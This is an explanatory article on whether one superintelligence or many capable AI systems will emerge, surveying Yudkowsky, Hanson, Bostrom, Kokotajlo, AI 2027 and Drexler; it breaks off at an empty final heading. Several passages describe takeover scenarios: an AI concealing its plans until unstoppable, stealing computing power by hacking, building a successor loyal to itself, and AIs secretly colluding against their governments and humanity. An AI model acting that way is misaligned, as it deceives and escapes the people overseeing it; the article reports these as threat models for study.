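# Why a single centralised superintelligence is thought unlikely, and what that means for AI governance

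## What a centralised superintelligence would be

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Nobody has built one. A centralised superintelligence would be one whose abilities, or the control over them, were concentrated in a single machine, laboratory or government. Early writers on advanced AI often assumed that the first system to far exceed human ability, or the group that built it, would end up in charge of the world. Many researchers now expect capability to stay spread among many systems, companies and states. Others still expect one system or group to dominate, and some expect many systems controlled by very few people.

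Whether governments expect one superintelligence or many capable systems affects their policies well before any superintelligence exists. A government that expects a single winner has reason to watch the leading project, take it over, or try to build a superintelligence first, while a government that expects thousands of capable systems with different owners will want auditors, liability rules, and standards for how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) deal with one another. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, warn that picturing one all-absorbing mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They prefer institutions in which AI systems check each other, such as a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring algorithm. But rules written for thousands of modest systems might do little to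 constrain one that had become far more capable than the rest.

States' expectations can also push them into a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Their best choice depends on the gap in capability between them, the risk of catastrophe and the size of the winner's advantage. When the two are nearly level, both may keep racing even though they accept that the race will probably end in catastrophe, because each fears the other moving first even more. With other values for these factors, both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each worries that the other will exploit its pause. A state that expected only a small advantage from winning would have less reason for either fear.

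### Superintelligence, takeoff and self-improvement

"Far exceeds the best humans" doesn't specify exactly which humans to compare with. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any individual, however clever (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard, requiring a system to be more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. A ministry or a multinational company already out-thinks any one person, so a machine could meet Good's standard and still be less capable than either. Genewein and colleagues add that even a system that met their standard would not be omnipotent.

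Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and that AI then does the research even better.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first such pile, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and activity doubled every two minutes. Growth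 was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces.

For AI, Yudkowsky sketches three cases:

- With *k* below one, each improvement makes the next one harder to find and progress fizzles out.
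- With *k* slightly above one, AI adds to economic growth in the way earlier inventions did, perhaps at a much higher rate, and people have some chance to react.
- With *k* well above one and short rounds, the first system to sustain the loop leaves everything else behind. This is the "hard takeoff", or "foom" in the slang of the field.

Genewein and colleagues make a related distinction between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant rate (dx/dt = rx), while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the growing quantity (dx/dt = rx², for instance), and the curve mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems meet friction long before that, and their growth flattens into an S-shaped curve. Nobody yet knows at what point friction would slow AI research done by AI.

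A fast takeoff would not by itself put anyone in charge. Yudkowsky distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. His example of a speed-up is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains do the work and the world economy doubles within months. If everyone speeds up at about the same rate, the balance of power may change little even though the world changes very quickly.

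### Singletons, decisive advantages and poles

The standard word for a world under one authority is "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows because the other followers reward compliance, provided it coordinates the behaviour of world society as a whole.

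Later accounts often omit two points in his paper. The first is that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. The second is that a singleton may be good, bad or neutral. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no participant can stop alone. But if a singleton goes bad, there is no better-run neighbour left to overtake it, take in its refugees or set an example for reformers.

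A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a guide for an online reading group, summarises the book's fifth chapter. The advantage is a capacity rather than an arrangement like a singleton, so either can occur without the other. A project might have the means to dominate the world and decline to use them, and the world's states might set up a common authority by treaty even if none of them was ahead.

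In a "unipolar" outcome a single actor dominates the world, and in a "multipolar" one several actors hold comparable power. Writers differ on what counts as an actor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who call the choice between the two outcomes the "polarity problem", count superintelligences that act autonomously in pursuit of power. *Superintelligence 17*, a later guide in the reading-group series, calls a situation multipolar if no single agent takes over the world, which leaves room for human agents. If a state commanded ten thousand obedient AI systems and, through them, everybody else, the world would be unipolar by this wider usage. A count of autonomous AIs would miss that, because the systems would have no ambitions of their own.

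### Three meanings of "centralised"

That last example shows that the word "centralised" is ambiguous. People use it to describe one system, one project that is far ahead of the others, or one person, firm or state that controls many systems.

A centralised superintelligence would be a single AI that does more or less everything, including designing drugs, running the power grid and writing its own successor, and is far more capable than any other AI. This is the image of superintelligence in popular fiction, and Evans and colleagues consider it "almost certainly wrong". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives an economic reason for doubt. A single frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and developers put their effort into routers, programs that send each job to a suitable model. General capability may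 then arise from many specialised agents working together, even though none of them has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI and describes it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

Whether one project is far ahead depends on when others build something comparable. Until they do, it may run a single system or a million copies. A reader of Grace's guide offered the United States of 1945 as a historical case, since for a time it alone had the atomic bomb and might have used it to dominate the world. Another reader doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace thought American domination plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have had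 a much harder time. The exchange is speculative, but it shows how far a monopoly on a weapon can fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

People most easily overlook the case in which one controller directs many systems. Suppose a government runs its police, tax office and army on a hundred thousand AI agents from ten suppliers, all taking orders from the same office. None of the agents is a superintelligence and no supplier is ahead of the others, yet power in that country is about as centralised as it could be. *Liberty by Design*, which is concerned with this kind of outcome, argues that automation will make seizing power substantially easier and more rewarding. It adds that nobody knows whether future AIs will be aligned (whether they will pursue the aims people intended for them), but many human leaders are already known not to be.

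Grace imagines an AI company that sells versions of its system to a range of organisations, each modified for the buyer's goals. The company's AI would in one sense have taken over the world, but the versions would act on behalf of much of society, so power might be no more concentrated than before.

Evidence that there won't be a single system may therefore have no bearing on whether there will be a single controller. Firms' preference for cheap specialised models is a good reason to doubt that one model will do all the world's thinking, but it doesn't show who will own the models, the router or the data centres. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself concedes that centralised systems of agents may suffer fewer inefficiencies than centralised human organisations do. If so, one office could run far more such systems than it could departments of people.

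The same caution applies to the experimental evidence from Evans and colleagues. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B do not improve simply by thinking longer. The models produce something like a debate among several points of view that question and correct one another. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this style, they found that it accounted for the models' better accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the style more common. This is an interesting finding about how good reasoning works, but it gives little reason to expect that power over AI will be plural, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, which one operator can run, copy or switch off. An argument against a single controller has to rest on facts about ownership, law and who is able to refuse an order.

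### How the single winner became the usual assumption

Later ideas about superintelligence grew from a 1965 passage by Good. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good does not claim in the passage that the machine or its owner would control the world.

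Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the main figure behind what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that the preferences of the first AI to strongly improve itself could largely determine the future of intelligent life from Earth, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). In late 2008 he debated Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They disagreed over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from the whole economy rather than from one machine pulling far ahead. They debated again in person in 2011 without settling the question.

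Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then gave the subject much of its vocabulary and brought it to a far larger audience. The book gives much more space to a single dominant agent than to a world of many, and a good deal of later work on AI safety took the same starting point. But there was no consensus on that starting point when the book came out. *Superintelligence 17* cautions that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably does not reflect a wider view that a singleton is more likely, and Grace's guide included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them.

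There are roughly three current views. The first is that a single system or project will come to dominate. Yudkowsky holds this view most clearly, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form, though not necessarily an AI. The second, which Hanson has argued since 2008 and Evans and colleagues argue now, is that capability will stay spread among many systems, with none dominant. *Liberty by Design* takes the third view, that there may be any number of systems and the likely danger is that a few people will control them.

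At the end of 2026, several companies, most of them in the United States and China, train models at or near the highest current level, and the leading ones are close in capability. The recent results that Genewein and colleagues list include candidate refutations, by both OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude, of the same conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are. They also conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. If that trend continued, many others could afford to do what only the richest developers can do now. They make an exception for work that strictly requires the newest and strongest models, such as a contest between adversaries.

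## The case that one system or project would come to dominate

The argument for a single winner is a chain of five steps, each with an assumption of its own.

1. A project builds an AI that can do AI research well enough to improve itself. This assumes that progress depends mostly on thinking, and much less on things an AI can't hurry, such as building chip factories.
2. The improvements compound. This assumes that each one helps the AI's research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next.
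3. The project pulls away before anyone else gets that far. This assumes that rounds of improvement are short compared with its lead, and that rivals can't buy, copy or steal most of what it discovers.
4. It turns capability into money, weapons, computers and influence over people. This assumes that enough intelligence can make up for starting without an army or a territory.
5. It stops its rivals from catching up, since any of them might later undo what it has done. This assumes that the leader can act as a single agent and is willing to.

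*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points to a further assumption in the second step, that self-improvement must be the fastest way for an AI to get better. An AI that could improve faster by buying other people's discoveries would grow along with everyone else.

The probability that five uncertain steps all hold would normally be small, but these five are not independent. Yudkowsky imagines a scenario, which he doesn't consider plausible, where a trick yields superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) five seconds after somebody finds it. No runner-up would happen to find the trick in the same five seconds, so if returns at the second step were steep enough, the third step would hold almost regardless of anything else.

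### Yudkowsky's fast, local takeoff

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Spending the interest gives a steady income, while using it to buy more bonds gives exponential growth (dy/dt = my, where *m* is the rate of return). Evolution improved brains, and human brains have improved technology, but they have not been able to redesign themselves. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would use each improvement to help make the next. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because a takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

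One reader objected that *m* can take any value and that nothing in the equation separates slow from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months when he admitted that nobody could calculate the curve. He replied that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. His logic is fair, but it assumes that the possible speeds are spread over a range much wider than the human one, and the post gives only loose reasons for this.

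One of those reasons is that an AI's resources could jump. An AI that expected its planned improvements to take fifty years might rent a vast amount of computing power, or break into badly defended machines across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the planned improvements would take five years, and every later one would also run on the added computing power. By comparison, hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. Yudkowsky also expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a related possibility, a feedback loop driven by better software alone while the amount of hardware stays constant.

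By 2013 he had set the starting point well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. His median guess was that the loop would need something much more capable than an improved version of existing self-optimising programs, but significantly less capable than many fast-running copies of John von Neumann. An AI might be very good at computer science but poor at charming people. As evidence that the last stretch isn't especially hard, he cited evolution, which took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. He allowed that the difficulties could be distributed differently for engineers, though he would be astonished if they were. In 2008 he had called the small gap between chimpanzee and human brains only a light suggestion of a threshold, which seems about right.

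None of this yet explains why only one project would benefit. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the country with the most doesn't pull further and further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year against Australia's 3 because it could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans, on the other hand, left chimpanzees further and further behind because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether a takeoff stays local therefore depends on whether advances spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genetic improvements do within a species.

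Competing AIs would be like species if there were few of them, they kept their research secret, and their designs differed so much that one could make little use of another's improvements. A surge in ability late in the process would then increase the leader's advantage enormously. A rival only seven days behind could face a system able to shut it down, and the result would be a singleton. AIs would be like countries if their designs converged and one could earn more by selling an innovation to thousands of others than by keeping it, as Hanson expected.

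Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mostly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh every other factor. He also relied, to a lesser degree, on the variety of AI designs at the time, though he respected Hanson's argument that they would converge and granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing. Hanson's view on convergence has held up better, since the leading developers now mostly train large neural networks of the same broad family. Training a new one takes months, so a seven-day lead wouldn't cover even one round of improvement by that method. Such a lead might matter much more to an AI that could improve itself without retraining.

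### Bostrom's route from a lead to a singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses the later steps at greater length. In the fourth chapter, Bostrom models the speed of takeoff as the rate at which a system's intelligence rises, which equals the effort put into improving the system ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant.

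A slow takeoff in his terms lasts decades or longer, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog summary of the book, reports that experts' combined estimates put the chance of superintelligence following human-level AI at 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. On those estimates, even a moderate takeoff was far from certain. But the survey is more than a decade old and predates systems that could do much AI research.

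The fifth chapter compares the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start over its competitors. In past races for strategic technologies, the second country has often succeeded within months or a few years of the first. A takeoff lasting days would probably end before the runner-up's began, while one lasting decades would give competitors plenty of time to imitate the leader. With a takeoff of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

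Bostrom's sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that could turn an AI's capability into power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI wouldn't need all six at first, because one could lead to others. For example, an AI skilled at hacking could steal computing power and use it to become a better strategist. In Bostrom's illustrative scenario, the AI hides its plans until nobody can stop it, then acts openly. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories.

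This step has the least evidence. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that an AI could produce many hypotheses but would still have to test them, which in physics may take something like a particle accelerator. Another replied that Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate how much observation a capable AI would need. He may be right, but nobody has shown how much observation would be enough for a new weapon or factory.

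A state that already had an army and factories would have less to build before it could dominate. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage for a nation. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, he expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI. He also thinks American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the trained model, which would make the advantage depend on keeping the model secret.

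### Why a leader would use its advantage, and keep it

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses nuclear weapons as an analogy to explain the last step. A country that has the bomb, and knows its rival will have one next year, can strike now and win or accept a long stand-off. The rival can surrender beforehand or gamble on sabotage. John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. Alexander thinks the logic was sound and that superintelligence would be more tempting to use, because it might allow bloodless regime change. But the United States did not attack, so his example also shows that a country in the lead can have this incentive and not act on it.

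Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons than human rulers to hold back from expanding its power. Rulers gain less and less from each extra province. They also dislike risk, follow moral rules, can't be sure how a war will end, and fear that their own generals will turn on them. An AI that could always use more resources to further its goal wouldn't become satisfied in the same way. It might also estimate its chances better, and it could staff its whole organisation with copies of itself.

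The copies matter because empires have often failed from within. In AD 9 the Germanic leader Arminius, who had served as a Roman officer, led three legions into an ambush and destroyed them. An empire has to rule through people who have their own ambitions and whose reports reach the capital late and slanted. Identical copies of an AI would start with the same goals and could pass whole bodies of knowledge to one another. An AI ruler also would not grow old and leave heirs to fight over the succession. *Hard Takeoff* makes a similar point about scale, arguing that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as one who has read every paper and can connect them all.

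Hanson suggests that a very large machine mind might lack the internal bandwidth to stay whole and would split into parts with local goals. Yudkowsky thinks this wrongly attributes human habits to machines. He says people compete within groups because evolution made them selfish, whereas the cells of one brain, or the members of an insect colony with a shared genetic fate, don't seem to compete in this way. But copies of an AI doing different jobs would learn different things, and their aims might drift apart.

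An AI that builds a better AI has to make sure that the new one shares its goals, which is the same problem its human makers faced. Yudkowsky expects a project that insists on proof of this at every round of improvement to lose time to less careful competitors.

### Kokotajlo's argument about leads and leaks

Much of the case so far depends on a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to make the case without one. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's claim that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still saw a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

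He begins with military history. He believes that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead today. Technology projects already get that far ahead of each other.

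In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries as well as the ones it keeps to itself, so the leader is whichever project has hoarded the most discoveries. It can keep its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Secrets get out through leaks, spies and sales. He expected leaking and spying to become only slightly more common, even as research ran at machine speed, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but an entire economy leaks more than one company does.

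In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He says six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started with, it would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and the lower end of that range is well below thirty.

Christiano objected that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more inventions, so a project that kept its inventions to itself would fall behind projects that sold theirs. Kokotajlo answered that investors, parent companies or governments could fund a project for several years. Others pointed out that in an economy growing so fast, a backer that started out rich would soon be poor compared with companies that had been selling throughout. Kokotajlo largely conceded this, but suggested that a government could tax the whole growing economy and spend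 the money on one secret project, or that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as leading developers now do.

Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed about coalitions against the leader. Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that a coalition that open would leak its discoveries to the project it was trying to contain, and that one tight enough to keep secrets would itself be a project run by a few people. He thought the most likely result was two or three blocs of nearly equal strength rather than a single winner.

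Other readers challenged the historical examples. One argued that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied its tanks. The same reader noted that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo said he might be wrong about Germany and wasn't sure what to learn from Afghanistan. Another reader observed that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, while an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés could draw on Spain, on weapons that Mexico had never seen, and on local allies.

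Kokotajlo himself found a more serious fault. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, says that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and everyone else gains 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, those 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, they stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. But if 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

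A commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking gap in time wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo replied that maybe it did, but that a project three years ahead before the speed-up would still have to build up a hoard of ideas equal to thirty years of progress at the old pace. He now thought that the more widely a takeoff was distributed, the less likely anyone was to dominate. He still held that faster progress shortens the lead needed for dominance, and he guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

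The review also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano, who had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that captured the US government from inside, through lobbying and activism, rather than going to war with it. He thought the company's own AIs would probably have taken control of the company first.

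### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, presents the whole chain as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents mainly to do AI research. China concentrates its own effort in one company, DeepCent, and steals a copy of an OpenBrain model early in 2027. The theft brings DeepCent within a couple of months of OpenBrain, but DeepCent has less computing power and can't close the rest of the gap. By the autumn OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4, which together do about a year of research every week. Its staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned.

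The story then divides. In one ending, a small oversight committee keeps Agent-4 working because DeepCent is so close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the government comes to rely on it. The American and Chinese AIs later end the arms race between their countries by designing a single system to replace them both, which people on both sides believe will serve them. The new system serves the AIs' own aims instead. It controls everything, and it kills humanity in 2030.

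In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. The government pools the computing power of other American companies so that the country keeps its lead during the delay, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. This system makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese system is misaligned and betrays its own government for a share of space's resources. A few Americans end up with enormous power.

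OpenBrain's lead never becomes large enough for it to ignore DeepCent, and both endings depend on a deal between two AIs. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that machines might reach such deals more easily than people do, because two programs could inspect each other's code and check that a promise would hold. Nobody can check a human that way, so humans might be left out of the agreement.

The scenario shows what the single-winner argument depends on when the race is close, though it isn't evidence that events will go this way. Agent-4 does a year of research each week, so a two-month lead amounts to eight or nine years of research. OpenBrain also makes most of its progress in-house, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument requires. If Agent-4 were much slower, or if OpenBrain depended more on published research, DeepCent would have a far better chance of staying level.

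The authors have revised their dates more than once. At the end of 2025 they expected coding to be fully automated a few years later than they had when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo and a group of co-authors have since written "AI 2040", which recommends ways to delay superintelligence. Under its proposals, as Lawfare describes them, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither felt it had to race. That openness would also make it very hard for either country to gain a lead by keeping discoveries secret.

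## The case that capability will stay spread among many systems

Hanson thinks AI progress depends on far more discoveries than any single project could make, so even the leader has to keep buying and copying from everyone else. If he is right, no treaty is needed to stop one country or company from dominating the world by hoarding its advances. Others doubt that there will be a single winner for different reasons. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent. Paul Christiano expects systems nearly as capable as the first superintelligence to have transformed the world before it arrives. A group at Google DeepMind thinks that cheap specialised systems working together may reach general intelligence before any one model does.

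### Hanson's many small innovations

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario Hanson doubts. A small team with a single AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in software architecture and applies it to the system. In the version Hanson usually attacks, the system goes within weeks from being one that a person with ordinary tools could normally beat to one that can take over the world.

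Hanson accepts that machines will probably outdo people at nearly every mental task one day, and that growth may then be much faster and quite uneven, but he finds it implausible that one project could out-invent the rest of the world. In his view, intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and most tasks draw on many separate skills, or modules. Evolution gave the human brain a large stock of good modules, and programmers have spent some seventy years building libraries of their own. A system that was good at most things would probably need thousands of good modules. Inventing better software is also a broad task, so such a project would have to improve a great many modules at once. Hanson thinks that is far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could manage.

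He then asks why a small project would innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. He points out, as Christiano later did in reply to Kokotajlo, that a team that kept its improvements secret would lose the sales that pay for its next project. Better tools for writing software wouldn't put the team far ahead if its competitors could buy tools nearly as good. He adds that most advances in software have had to wait until hardware was cheap enough, and hardware gets cheaper for everybody.

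Hanson compares believers in a sudden local takeoff to somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who builds an industry alone and then uses it to threaten the town. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, people and places.

All this assumes that innovation in AI isn't very "lumpy", Hanson's word for progress that comes in a few big steps. In a 2019 conversation summarised by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he asked for examples that might change his mind, namely lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance.

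Machine learning has since come close to supplying a single method that improves hundreds of abilities together. Large neural networks trained mostly on text can translate, write programs and summarise contracts, although nobody built a module for each. This is the best objection to Hanson, who pictured intelligence as thousands of separately built parts. But much of the improvement came from more hardware and data, along with a long series of refinements, and several companies were soon doing the same thing. Hanson seems to have been wrong about the separate parts but largely right that a project can't keep this sort of gain to itself for long.

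Big steps can also come from rearranging what already exists. Malcolm McLean changed world trade by reorganising shipping around a standard metal box, using existing ships, lorries and ports. But other shipping lines adopted containers too, and he never controlled the industry. A big step produces a single winner only if its owner can exploit it before others copy it.

In an interview with Bergal (2019), Hanson put human-level AI a century away, perhaps several, which now looks much too slow. His argument against a local takeoff doesn't depend on that date, but both follow from his belief that AI advances by slowly accumulating parts, so an error in the forecast is some reason to doubt the argument.

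In an essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gives the "foom" scenario a probability of "much less than one percent". He reasons that very lumpy advances are rare, as are advances that improve many abilities at once, and that projects seldom keep a powerful technology secret for long. An advance with all three properties should be rarer still. One reader objected that lumpiness and breadth go together, because an AI that could improve itself would progress quickly. If so, Hanson can't treat the two as independent.

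Hanson's "much less than one percent" is also his estimate for a scenario that requires much more than the rise of a dominant system. The AI has to become an agent with its own goals, those goals have to change radically as it grows, and its owners have to miss the change even though they test and monitor a very profitable product. A company that dominated the world with an AI that did exactly as it was told would not fit this scenario, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely a single winner is.

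### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services". A service is a system that does a bounded job, such as translating a text or planning a robot's movements. Drexler expects services to multiply until together they can do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. If his model is feasible, a single general agent would offer no additional capability.

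Drexler expects this future because advances in AI allow people to automate more and more human tasks, and the parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks. People will therefore be able to automate those parts too, a few at a time, and each newly automated part will speed up work on the rest. AI improves AI, as in Yudkowsky's account, but the improvement is spread across a large collection of tools, none of which has to rewrite itself. The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in his February 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, observed that Drexler had removed the "self-" from recursive self-improvement.

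Drexler uses translation as his example. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. It would not need the tools used to develop translation systems. A separate service could do that development better, with far more computing power and pooled experience from every copy in use, much as a company can train its self-driving cars on the millions of miles its fleet drives each day.

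Drexler also answers two common arguments that somebody is bound to build a general, self-improving agent. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably turn into such an agent. He replies that automated research can improve AI without any agent at the centre. The second is that the agent would be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. He replies that armies, hospitals and companies want particular jobs done, such as disarming an opponent or caring for a patient, and services can do those jobs. Scientific curiosity might still lead people to build an open-ended agent, but he considers curiosity a weaker force than military or commercial competition.

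The model depends on dividing large jobs into smaller ones without losing much. McCluskey tested this with the example of curing cancer. On Drexler's plan, people would break the goal into narrower ones, with much help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed the checking might delay a cure by hours or months compared with an agent that pursued it without those checks. He wasn't sure the delay would tempt people to use the agent instead, but he thought the case was close enough to be unsettling.

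Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more damaging objection. He wrote that deep learning has shown that a system trained end to end on a whole task beats one assembled by engineers from parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be following. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it. Hanson quotes other objections, including that many complex tasks don't split neatly, that services needing similar abilities might as well merge, and that requiring people to be able to understand how every module connects to the others would be very uncompetitive. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), considered Drexler's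 ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

Events since 2019 have mostly supported the critics' view of how developers build AI. Drexler had little to say about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies train once and then adapt to thousands of uses, and his report led many readers to imagine a separate model for each task. Today one model can both translate letters and debug programs. It can still do each as a bounded job that ends when the user has the result, so Drexler's idea of services describes how AI is sold better than how it is built. Companies also increasingly sell agents that work on their own for hours, which further blurs the line between safe services and unsafe agents, a line Drexler himself said was not a bright one.

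Hanson defended Drexler using the economics of the firm. Economists have studied in detail when a firm makes something itself and when it buys it. A firm tends to make the things that need close coordination with its main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms are usually more efficient. People still tend to overestimate how large unregulated companies would grow, as Marx and Engels did when they expected each industry to end up under one monopolist. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics ignore this research because they assume that AI will be unlike earlier software and business.

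He expects the market to find a limit to how much one agent should do. There probably is such a limit, but it may be much higher for copies of one AI, which might be far easier to manage than people.

Drexler's claims are also weaker than the title of his report might suggest. He asks for his model to receive "substantial and arguably predominant weight" in thinking about AI safety. He thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody prevents it, since advanced services would make them easier to build, and he hopes that by then other services will be good enough to keep such agents in check. One company could own every service in his model, and he says that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation and that accelerating progress could strongly concentrate capabilities.

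### Christiano's slightly worse systems

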